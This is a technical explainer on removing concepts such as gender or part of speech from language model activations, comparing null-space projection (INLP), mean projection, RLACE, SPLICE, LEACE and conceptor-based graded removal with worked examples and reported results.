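# Graded and hard removal of concepts from language model activations

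## What it means to remove a concept from activations

Concept removal, or concept erasure, suppresses one kind of information inside a neural network without retraining it. A researcher picks a property, such as the gender of the person in a sentence, the sentiment of a review or the part of speech of a word. They then edit the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so that these contain less information about the property or none at all. The edit is usually one matrix multiplication at a chosen point in the network. Some methods delete parts of the activations entirely, while others only shrink them.

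### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is that token's activation. In BERT, a 2018 Google language model used in much of the early research on removal, an activation has 768 entries. In larger models, it has several thousand.

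Each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the new activation as the sum of the old one, a contribution from attention (which brings in information from other tokens), and a contribution from a feed-forward network (which processes each token separately). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

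An edit at one layer therefore affects the layers after it. If a researcher multiplies the activation x at layer 10 by a matrix M, layer 11 receives Mx, adds its own contribution and passes on the result. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses interventions of this general kind to measure how much later layers depend on earlier ones. However, the later layers are nonlinear and may rebuild a concept from traces that the edit missed. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure that edits every layer in turn.

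A matrix can pick out a concept like gender if that concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". If the same difference links many such pairs, it is a direction for gender, and moving a word's vector along it changes the gender and little else. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists similar findings in language models for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude and longitude of places. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises work in which researchers found directions for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pushing activations along these directions changed the model's preferences and its rate of misaligned behaviour.

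Not every concept is a direction. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so deleting two directions would still remove it. A concept is harder to remove with a matrix when the length of the vector carries the information, as in small recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric shells. How the researcher defines the concept also matters. One team trained classifiers on the activations of a model that plays the board game Othello. The classifiers told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my disc" from "your disc" with 99%. The methods in this report all assume that a concept varies along a set of directions, called the concept subspace, and they can only be as good as that assumption.

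### A picture in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had only two entries, so that each activation is a point on a sheet of paper. The activations for sentences about men form one cloud of points, and those for sentences about women form another. The arrow from one cloud's centre to the other's has the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1.

The activation x = (2, 1) extends a distance of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along v, found by multiplying the matching entries of v and x and adding the results. Its component along v is therefore 2 × v = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. This operation is a projection. It moves every point parallel to v onto the line perpendicular to v, and the centres of the two clouds land on the same point. Its matrix is I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and vvᵀ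 is the table of products of v's entries with one another.

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. For the projection above, the null space is the line along v, so the projection removes the input's component along v.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations. A linear probe for gender computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, using weights w, then adds a constant and predicts "woman" if the result is above zero. In two dimensions, the boundary between its predictions is a straight line. The probe's null space is the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero, so adding one of them to an activation does not change the probe's score. Null-space projection is named for moving every activation into this space.

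The covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of activations. To compute it, we shift the cloud so that its average is zero, multiply each activation x by its transpose to get a matrix, and average these matrices. Without the shift, the same average is the second-moment matrix R. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvectors are the axes of an ellipse around the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along its long axis and 1 along its short one.

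The long axis does not always separate the groups. If the two clouds lie side by side like lanes of a road, most of the variation runs along the road, but gender corresponds to the lane a point is in. A probe would find the direction across the road, while the largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction along it.

### Deleting and shrinking

Null-space projection deletes the directions that linear probes use to detect the concept. Its best-known form, INLP, repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions it uses. Least-squares erasure, or LEACE, also deletes directions, but makes the smallest edit that stops any linear probe from doing better than a constant guess. Conceptors instead multiply the activation's component along each direction by a number between 0 and 1, shrinking it most where examples of the concept vary most.

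The argument for shrinking directions rather than deleting them is that concepts rarely have clear boundaries. *A conceptor by any other name*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 275 vectors that each represent a persona, such as a pirate or an accountant. A researcher who defines the "persona" subspace as the ten directions of greatest variation has to treat the tenth as essential and the eleventh as irrelevant. A graded method needs no such cutoff, but the researcher still has to choose how strongly to shrink the directions.

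Hard removal in language processing goes back to Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. To find a gender direction, they took the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and extracted the direction that explained most of the variation among those differences. They then subtracted the component along this direction from every word that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", but left it in words such as "queen". Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than half a point. The paper also describes a soft version, with a parameter that balances removal against preserving the original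 vectors, but it removed less of the bias.

Jaeger (2014) introduced conceptors in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* to solve a different problem, which was how one recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, could store several patterns and replay any of them on demand. When a sine wave drives a network of 100 neurons, the network's states form a cloud whose shape can be described by an ellipsoid. A conceptor is a matrix with the same axes as the ellipsoid, but a formula squeezes their lengths to between 0 and 1, by an amount that depends on a parameter called the aperture. Inserting this matrix into the feedback loop confined the activity to the ellipsoid, and the network replayed the matching pattern.

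Conceptors were originally used to keep directions. Removal uses the complement of a conceptor C, I − C, which shrinks the directions that C keeps. According to Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, researchers applied the complement to word vectors in 2019 and began using conceptors to steer large language models in 2024.

### What people want from removal

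The oldest motive for removing a concept is fairness. A system that predicts someone's profession from a short biography should not use gender, and one way to prevent this is to remove gender from the vectors it receives. Privacy is a similar motive. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The vectors may also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment, which the recipient has no need to know.

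Removing a concept can also test whether the model uses it. A probe can show that an activation contains information, but not that the model relies on that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed linguistic properties from BERT's final activations and measured how well it still predicted words. Probes predicted coarse part of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing it lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from the specific directions removed. Probes also identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet removing that property left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. In those tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting.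 When the word was hidden, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the contrast with part of speech holds there too.

The third use is to stop a model from doing something. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) describes a projection that zeroes the dimensions for harmful concepts each time the model produces a token. *MidSteer* (2026) points out that a developer can often multiply such an edit's matrix into the model's existing weights, so the edit need not slow the model down.

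### How to judge a method

The obvious way to measure removal is by how much of the concept or behaviour disappears. A concept can become hard to read from the activations while the model's text stays much the same, so researchers who care about behaviour have to look at the text. *GAPS* (2026), which tests a related way of editing activations, steers models away from concepts such as "baby" and "football" and uses another language model to check whether the concept still appears in their output.

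Removing a concept can also cause collateral damage, the loss of anything other than the target. *GAPS* measures this with perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) compared how often a classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions in the biography task. Removing gender from BERT's vectors roughly halved the gap between men and women, from 0.184 to 0.095, but lowered accuracy on professions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

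A method can do well on both counts and still leave the concept recoverable. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) criticized the 2016 method for this in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender lean before editing and trained a new classifier on the edited vectors of 1,000 of them. It predicted the lean of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% on the unedited vectors. Most words had kept their neighbours. For example, "nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Their classifier was nonlinear, which left open whether a linear one could do the same. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on another set of word vectors and found that a newly trained linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy after they deleted ten hand-picked gender directions.

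### Frozen readouts and retrained probes

Whether a concept counts as removed depends on whether the component that reads the activations is retrained after the edit. A frozen readout is a classifier or later layer that keeps its weights from before the edit, while a retrained probe learns new weights from the edited activations.

In the earlier example, a readout with weights v gives 2 for x = (2, 1) and 0 after the projection. If the edit only halves the component along v, the activation becomes (1.4, 0.2) and the frozen readout gives 1, which is below a detection threshold of 1.5. Retraining the probe can double its weights and restore the output to 2. After the projection, no choice of weights can recover the component along v, because it is exactly zero for every activation.

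The same holds in any number of dimensions. At any finite aperture, the eigenvalues of a conceptor C are below 1, so the complement I − C never shrinks a direction to zero and therefore has an inverse. If A is the matrix of the edit, a probe with weights w on the original activations gives exactly the same output as a probe on the edited activations whose weights are the transposed inverse of A times w.

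Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, compared graded and hard removal on three language models and seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. After each edit, they trained a new linear probe and tested it on questions not used to fit either the edit or the probe. Balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5, was 0.893 both before the edit and after the conceptor complement. It fell to 0.663 after LEACE and to 0.669 after INLP had deleted 20 directions, while deleting random directions barely changed it. Accuracy stayed well above chance even after the hard methods, which does not contradict the theory, because LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it and new data can differ.

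The right test depends on where the edited activations go. The later layers of a running language model are a frozen readout because their weights were set before the edit, so shrinking a direction weakens what they compute from it. The hospital needs a test with retrained probes. He et al. assume an attacker who already knows the sensitive attribute for some patients and can train a new classifier on the edited vectors. A fair classifier also needs this test if its developer retrains the last layer after the edit, as Ravfogel et al. do.

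## Hard removal by null-space projection

### Deleting one direction, then several

The simplest hard edit is the projection from the two-dimensional example. It deletes one direction, given by a vector w, from every activation. If w has length 1, the projection replaces each activation x with x − (w·x)w, where w·x is how far x extends along w. This is the same as multiplying x by the matrix I − wwᵀ. If w has some other length, we first divide wwᵀ by the squared length of w. The projection doesn't change anything perpendicular to w.

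To delete a k-dimensional subspace, we pick k perpendicular unit vectors that span it, write them as the columns of a matrix U, and multiply each activation by I − UUᵀ. This removes the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. It also removes part of any other concept whose subspace overlaps with the deleted one, and *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) gives a formula for the average loss.

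The columns of U have to be perpendicular. Suppose we delete the direction (1, 0) from the activation (1, 1), which leaves (0, 1), and then delete the direction (0.6, 0.8). The result is (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along (1, 0) again. The two directions span the whole plane, so deleting both correctly would leave (0, 0).

### INLP step by step

Researchers rarely know a concept's directions in advance. INLP, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns them from labelled examples:

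1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations, and rescale its weights to a vector w₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply every activation by P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every activation, so its prediction is always the same.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, which gives w₂, and project again with P₂ = I − w₂w₂ᵀ.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, or for a fixed number of rounds.
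5. Multiply the projections together. The product is the finished edit, and it applies to new activations without any further training.

One round is usually not enough, because a probe can be accurate without using every direction that carries the concept. Suppose activations have two independent entries. They average (1, 1) for women and (−1, −1) for men, but the standard deviation within each group is 0.1 for the first entry and 1 for the second. The best linear probe weights the first entry 100 times as heavily as the second because it is much less noisy. Deleting the probe's direction therefore removes almost all of the first entry but leaves the second nearly intact. If the entries are normally distributed and the groups are equally large, a new probe still identifies gender with about 84% accuracy. Another round reduces accuracy to chance, but it also removes the only remaining dimension.

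The product of two projections is not always a projection, as the example with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) showed. INLP avoids this problem because w₂ comes from activations that have no component along w₁. If training starts from zero weights, gradient descent builds w₂ by adding up multiples of those activations, so w₂ has no component along w₁ either. With w₁ and w₂ perpendicular, the product simplifies to

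P₂P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ,

which is the formula for deleting a two-dimensional subspace. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and the order of the rounds makes no difference. The same argument covers any number of rounds. In practice rounding errors build up, so Ravfogel and colleagues store all the directions and recompute the projection from them after each round.

For a concept with two values, a probe has a single weight vector, so each round removes at most one dimension. It removes none only if the new vector lies within the span of the earlier ones. After n rounds, activations that spanned r dimensions still span at least r − n. The losses can add up. In the biography experiment described earlier, the researchers trained 300 probes on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors.

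### The word-vector experiment

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe word vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They ranked the words by their component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", then took the 7,500 most male-biased, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral words with almost no component in that direction. In each of 35 rounds, they trained a linear classifier to separate the three groups and projected the vectors onto its null space. They held back 30% of the words for testing.

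Before the edit, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier reached 49.3%, about chance, though a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Removing the directions learned in ten rounds of INLP reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ten hand-picked directions mentioned earlier.

Most words kept sensible neighbours. The three words closest to "lawyers" did not change. First names changed more: the nearest neighbour of "Robert" went from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and the nearest neighbour of "Sophia" went from "Anna" to "Hagia". Many professions also stayed close to words that had been biased in the same direction before the edit, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Gonen and Goldberg had criticised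 the 2016 method for the same problem.

Removing gender from the word vectors by projection raised the correlation between their distances and human judgements of similarity, as measured on the SimLex-999 test, from 0.373 to 0.489. This puzzled the researchers, because deleting dimensions can only lose information. They guessed that gender had been distorting the similarities.

### Deleting only the difference between class means

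*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which uses no probe. The method averages the vectors in each class, subtracts one average from the other and deletes the resulting direction. In the example with a noisy second entry, the difference between the averages is (2, 2). Deleting that direction makes the two groups identical and leaves one dimension intact, while INLP had to delete both. For a concept with n classes, mean projection deletes n − 1 directions.

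The paper attributes INLP's slowness to the type of classifier. A support vector machine, the linear classifier in the word-vector experiment, places its boundary to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. Unlike class means, which depend on every point, this boundary depends only on the points nearest the gap. Thousands of points deeper inside each class have no influence on the deleted direction, and they may still be easy to separate after the projection.

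Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the word-vector experiment with two classes. One mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. The researchers also counted changes among the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

INLP still had the better SimLex-999 score, so the team checked whether its extra rounds were removing subtler traces of gender. Most of the gain came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when linear accuracy was already close to chance. When the team followed one mean projection with 34 deletions of random directions, the score rose to 0.478 on average, close to INLP's 0.489. Even 35 random deletions with no gender removal raised it to 0.447. The improvement that had puzzled Ravfogel and colleagues therefore seems to come mostly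 from having fewer dimensions, regardless of which ones are removed.

The results on the biographies were closer. With BERT, INLP reduced the gap between men and women by 64%, with a profession accuracy of 74.7%, while mean projection reduced the gap by 52%, with an accuracy of 75.2%. Mean projection involved more than one deletion here, because the researchers computed a separate gender direction for each of the 28 professions.

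The method's weakness is that a few extreme points can pull a class's mean away from most of the class. The paper also offers a version based on the Tukey median, a kind of central point that outliers barely move, and proves that this version performs close to the best possible in the worst case. However, finding this median takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions. The plain mean also has theoretical support, because linear guardedness holds exactly when the class means are equal.

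*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the methods on BERT using concepts with many classes. One concept, a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (such as subject or object), had 41 classes. INLP produced 779 weight vectors for it, more than BERT has dimensions, so many of them must have overlapped. Mean projection used 41 vectors. BERT's word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7% after INLP and to 79.5% after mean projection.

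Deleting as many random directions as INLP had used reduced accuracy to 4.7%, even lower than after INLP, so the drop after INLP doesn't show whether BERT relies on grammatical relations. Deleting 41 random directions left accuracy at 94.0%, so the drop after mean projection does reflect the loss of the concept. INLP remains popular, though, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning mean projection or LEACE.

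### RLACE: a game against a linear adversary

Another way to avoid wasted directions is to search for the most damaging ones directly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat removal as a game between a linear probe and a projection. The researcher fixes k, the number of directions to delete. Training adjusts the probe's weights θ to predict the concept from the projected activations with as little error as possible, and adjusts the projection P to make that error as large as possible:

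min over θ, max over P, of the sum of ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here yₙ is the label of example n, and ℓ measures the error of the prediction. INLP optimizes only the probe in this problem. It finds the best probe and deletes its direction, without checking whether a different deletion would raise the next probe's error more.

If the probe minimises squared error and the concept has a single numerical label, deleting the direction given by the covariance between the activations and the label solves the game exactly. For two classes, this is the direction between the class means, so one deletion is enough. INLP's first direction is the same covariance multiplied by the inverse of the activations' second-moment matrix. The inverse gives more weight to entries that are typically smaller, which produced the 100-to-1 weighting in the earlier example.

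Classification has no such formula, and projections are hard to search in small steps because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) therefore searches the larger set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. Each training step updates the probe, updates the matrix, and then moves the matrix back into this set. During training, the matrix can shrink a direction instead of deleting it, but in the experiments it ended up close to a projection.

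On the GloVe gender data, removing one direction with RLACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50%. INLP had not reached chance after 20 directions, although Haghighatkhah and colleagues reported that it took 14 rounds. The 2020 INLP paper had concluded that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions, but the results from RLACE and mean projection suggest that much of that number came from how INLP searches.

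Researchers have also used RLACE on concepts other than gender. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the information in a language model's activations that shows whether an answer is correct. After the edit, probes could tell correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance.

RLACE needs more care to run than mean projection, which requires no training. In *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a project that removed shape, layout and line style from the activations of the image model CLIP, RLACE often removed a concept better with 10,000 training steps than with the default 75,000.

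### Does INLP delete useful directions?

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that INLP can harm other concepts as well as waste rounds. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, a gender probe will partly use profession, and INLP will then damage the model's information about profession. They proved that this can happen even when gender's own directions predict gender perfectly. This is because classifiers like the support vector machine are trained to widen the gap between classes, and giving some weight to profession can widen it without improving accuracy.

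Suppose an activation has one entry p for profession and one entry g for gender, and the gender probe has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes the two. After the projection, the profession entry is 0.64p − 0.48g. Two people with p = 0.5, one with g = 1 and the other with g = −1, now have profession entries of −0.16 and 0.80. A frozen classifier that predicts "surgeon" whenever this entry is above zero made that prediction for both people before the projection. Now it does so only for the second, so the projection has made its predictions unfairly depend on gender.

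To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the concept could not help the classifiers and removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing at every correlation they tried between negation and contradiction except zero. Tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy.

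Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one setting with artificial sentences, where the concept was length, accuracy on the main task began to drop at the seventh round of removal. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the first round.

These tests kept the main classifier frozen, whereas the procedure in the 2020 paper retrains the last layer after the projection. In that paper's biography experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues also added a partial safeguard by training each round's gender probe on people from a single randomly chosen profession, so the probe could not use differences between professions. This safeguard requires labels for the main task and protects only that task.

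The objection still applies when class means replace probes. If most surgeons in the data are men, the average activation for men differs from the average for women in profession as well as gender, so mean projection removes some information about both.

INLP's first author later co-wrote a more direct reply. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) accept that removal methods tend to remove other information too. A projection is defined by the directions it sends to zero and the space the activations land in. Linear guardedness restricts only the directions, so their method, SPLICE, chooses the space that keeps the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as profession, exactly the same. The projection is then oblique, meaning that activations move at a slant instead of perpendicular to the space where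 they land.

The landing space matters only for some uses. Holstege and colleagues prove that if a developer retrains a linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights), every projection that deletes the same directions leads to the same predictions, because the new weights make up for any difference. A frozen language model's weights can't adjust, so Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on the last layer of Llama models. They aimed to stop stereotypes about professions from influencing the choice between "he" and "she", while keeping factual gender in words such as "waitress".

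In Llama 2 7B, each additional point of male stereotype originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. After SPLICE, the factor was 0.79, where 1 means no influence. The factor for factual gender rose from 15.71 to 24.27 with SPLICE, while a generalised form of mean projection cut it to 5.90. In Llama 3 8B, the factual-gender factor fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLICE and to 3.50 with the generalised mean projection. SPLICE protects factual gender better, but preserving a covariance does not keep the model's behaviour the same. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers.

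### The number of deleted directions as a dial

Hard methods can also vary how much they remove, by changing the number of directions. In the 2020 paper's experiments on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues removed race from a sentiment classifier. Accuracy barely changed over the first 180 rounds, while the gap between groups shrank considerably. After that, both fell faster. They suggest choosing the number of rounds based on how much accuracy one is willing to give up.

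The number of directions to remove depends on the method. The RLACE paper compared removing 1 and 100 directions on biographies, using BERT vectors reduced to 300 dimensions and a retrained profession classifier. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
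| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from removing RLACE's first direction. Removing the other 99 lowered profession accuracy by 1.6 points and narrowed the gap only slightly more. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest k that maximizes the probe's error. The gap stayed well above zero even when linear probes could no longer detect gender, so removing more directions is not a reliable way to make the classifier fair.

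Deleting more directions also helps little if they are the wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) deleted ten directions associated with a text's language. The accuracy of frozen probes fell to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three of the four models, but new linear probes could still identify the language.

The number of deleted directions, k, gives only coarse control because every direction has a gain of either 0 or 1. Moving from k to k + 1 deletes a whole direction, including whatever it contributes to other concepts, and no value of k keeps 30% of it. *Beyond Accuracy* also tests subtracting only half of the component in the chosen subspace. This edit is milder, but it applies the same factor to every chosen direction, whether the concept varies along it a lot or a little. It also removes no direction completely, so a retrained probe can still recover the concept.

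## Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE)

*LEACE* proves that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when its classes have equal means, and uses this to derive the smallest edit that guards a concept. For a concept with two classes, that edit deletes the same direction as mean projection but changes the activations less.

### Why equal means defeat every linear probe

Suppose a fraction p of the people in a dataset are women, with label z = 1, and the rest are men, with label z = 0. A linear probe gives each person the score b + w·x, while a constant guess gives everyone the same score. The loss penalises scores that fit the labels badly, and training minimises its average. Linear guardedness means that no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

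With a convex loss, the loss of an average score is never more than the average loss of the separate scores (Jensen's inequality). Logistic loss, which logistic regression minimises, is convex. If two women get scores of −1 and 3, their losses are 1.31 and 0.05, an average of 0.68. If both got the average score of 1, each loss would be 0.31.

For two classes, three conditions are equivalent:

- The activations linearly guard the label.
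- Women and men have the same mean activation.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

Equal means imply guardedness, because for every linear probe there is a constant guess that does at least as well. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each woman's score with the women's average score, and each man's with the men's average, cannot raise the loss. Because the probe is linear, each group's average score is the score of its mean activation. If the two means are equal, everyone now has the same score, which is a constant guess.

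For the other direction, suppose the means differ. Under logistic loss, the best constant guess is a probe with weights w = 0 that gives everyone the same probability p of being a woman. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then the average of (p − z)x, which equals p(μ − μ₁), where μ₁ is the women's mean activation and μ is the mean over everyone. Since the means differ, the gradient is not zero, and a small step in the opposite direction gives a probe with lower loss than the constant guess.

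The covariance between the activation and the label is a vector s with one number per entry. It is the average of zx minus the average of z times the average of x, which works out as

s = p(μ₁ − μ) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the men's mean. It is therefore zero exactly when the means are equal. It is also the gradient above with its sign reversed, so the first step of training moves the probe's weights along s.

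The theorem concerns a linear probe's loss, so a linear rule can still have better than chance accuracy. Suppose activations have a single entry, with values −1, −1 and 2 for three women and 1, 1 and −2 for three men. Both groups average 0, so the entry guards gender. Yet the rule "below zero means woman" is right for four of the six people. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its loss is lowest when the weight is zero. He and colleagues similarly show that some linear scores can still rank women above men more often than not, although a probe trained to its optimum on the same data gives everyone the same score. Classes with equal means can also differ in spread, which nonlinear probes can detect (*MANCE*, 2026).

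### Deriving the smallest edit

An affine edit multiplies the activation x by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b. The edited activation Px + b has covariance Ps with the label, because adding a constant does not affect covariance. The edit therefore guards the concept exactly when Ps = 0, meaning s lies in the null space of P.

Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE uses the one that minimises the mean squared distance between the original and edited activations. The derivation below covers a label with two values and assumes that the covariance matrix S of the activations is invertible.

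Start with the number

u = sᵀS⁻¹(x − μ).

Up to a constant, u is the linear prediction of the label from the activation with the smallest squared error. For any weighted sum aᵀx of the activation's entries, the covariance with u is aᵀSS⁻¹s = aᵀs, which is also its covariance with the label, so the sum is uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with u. This helps because we can compute u from the activation without knowing the person's gender.

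Now take one entry of the activation and subtract the multiple of u that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with u. As in any regression, this multiple is the entry's covariance with u divided by the variance of u. The covariances for all the entries together make up s, and the variance is sᵀS⁻¹s. Doing this for every entry gives the LEACE formula:

r(x) = x − s · u / (sᵀS⁻¹s).

No other affine edit that guards the concept can be closer to the original. Any such edit replaces the entry with the same remainder plus an extra term that is also uncorrelated with u. The remainder differs from the original entry only by a multiple of u, so the extra term is uncorrelated with that difference. The mean squares of uncorrelated changes add (a constant shift adds its own square), so the extra term can only increase the distance.

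The same argument applies to any weighted sum of entries, so the LEACE edit is the smallest under ordinary distance and under distances that give some directions more weight. It leaves the mean activation unchanged because u is zero at the mean.

A concept with more than two classes has a covariance vector for each class, and the edit must make all of them zero. With k classes, at most k − 1 of these vectors are linearly independent, so LEACE deletes at most k − 1 dimensions. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and probes could still identify the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

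The method also works for numerical concepts if squared error is the loss, but the condition can be very restrictive. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole second vector as the concept to erase. In one of its examples, the covariance matrix between the two vectors is invertible, so the only edit that satisfies the condition is setting every activation to zero. This happens even though some of the covariances are small, because LEACE has no setting for ignoring weak correlations.

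### Centring, whitening, projecting and unwhitening

*LEACE* writes the same edit as a sequence of geometric steps, which also handles concepts with several classes. The paper illustrates the steps with a small dataset of four equally common activations. Two of them, (1, 2) and (−1, 0), have the label +1, while (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. The first entry contains no information about the label, and the second entry is the first plus the label. The activations' covariance with the label is s = (0, 1), and their covariance matrix S has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

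For the activation (1, 2), the steps are:

1. Centring: subtract the mean activation. Here the mean is zero, so the activation is still (1, 2).
2. Whitening: multiply by S^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of S. This stretches and squeezes the cloud until it has a variance of 1 in every direction. The activation becomes (0.45, 1.34), and s becomes (−0.45, 0.89).
3. Projecting: find the component of the whitened activation along the whitened s. The whitened s has length 1 and so does this component, which is therefore (−0.45, 0.89).
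4. Unwhitening: multiply that component by S^(1/2), which undoes the stretching. The result is (0, 1).

Subtracting (0, 1) from the original activation leaves (1, 1). The short formula gives the same answer, since u is the second entry minus the first, which is 1 here. The other activation that starts with 1, (1, 0), also moves to (1, 1), and the remaining two both move to (−1, −1). Each of these two points now represents one example of each label, so even a nonlinear probe could not tell the labels apart in this dataset.

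Whitening matters because activations are usually spread unevenly, and their entries are correlated. In the whitened space, perpendicular directions correspond to uncorrelated quantities, so an ordinary perpendicular projection is the one the derivation requires. If the activations do not vary in some direction, S has no inverse. The general formula then uses the pseudoinverse instead and leaves that direction unchanged.

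### Oblique and orthogonal projections

Mean projection would simply delete the second entry in this example, turning (1, 2) into (1, 0). Both edits move activations straight up or down, parallel to s. But mean projection puts them on the horizontal axis, at right angles to the movement, while LEACE puts them on the diagonal line through (1, 1). This makes mean projection an orthogonal projection and LEACE, in general, an oblique one. (If the mean activation is not zero, LEACE projects the centred activations and then adds the mean back.)

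*LEACE* notes that earlier work assumed erasure should use orthogonal projections, because these move each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane. But guardedness requires only that the edit delete s, and leaves open where the activations land. LEACE uses this freedom to keep as much as possible of what the deleted direction contained. In the example, the second entry is correlated with the first, so part of the second can be reconstructed from the first without bringing back the label. The mean squared edit is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection. Holstege and colleagues' SPLICE, which He and colleagues call SPLINCE, uses the same freedom to protect a second label.

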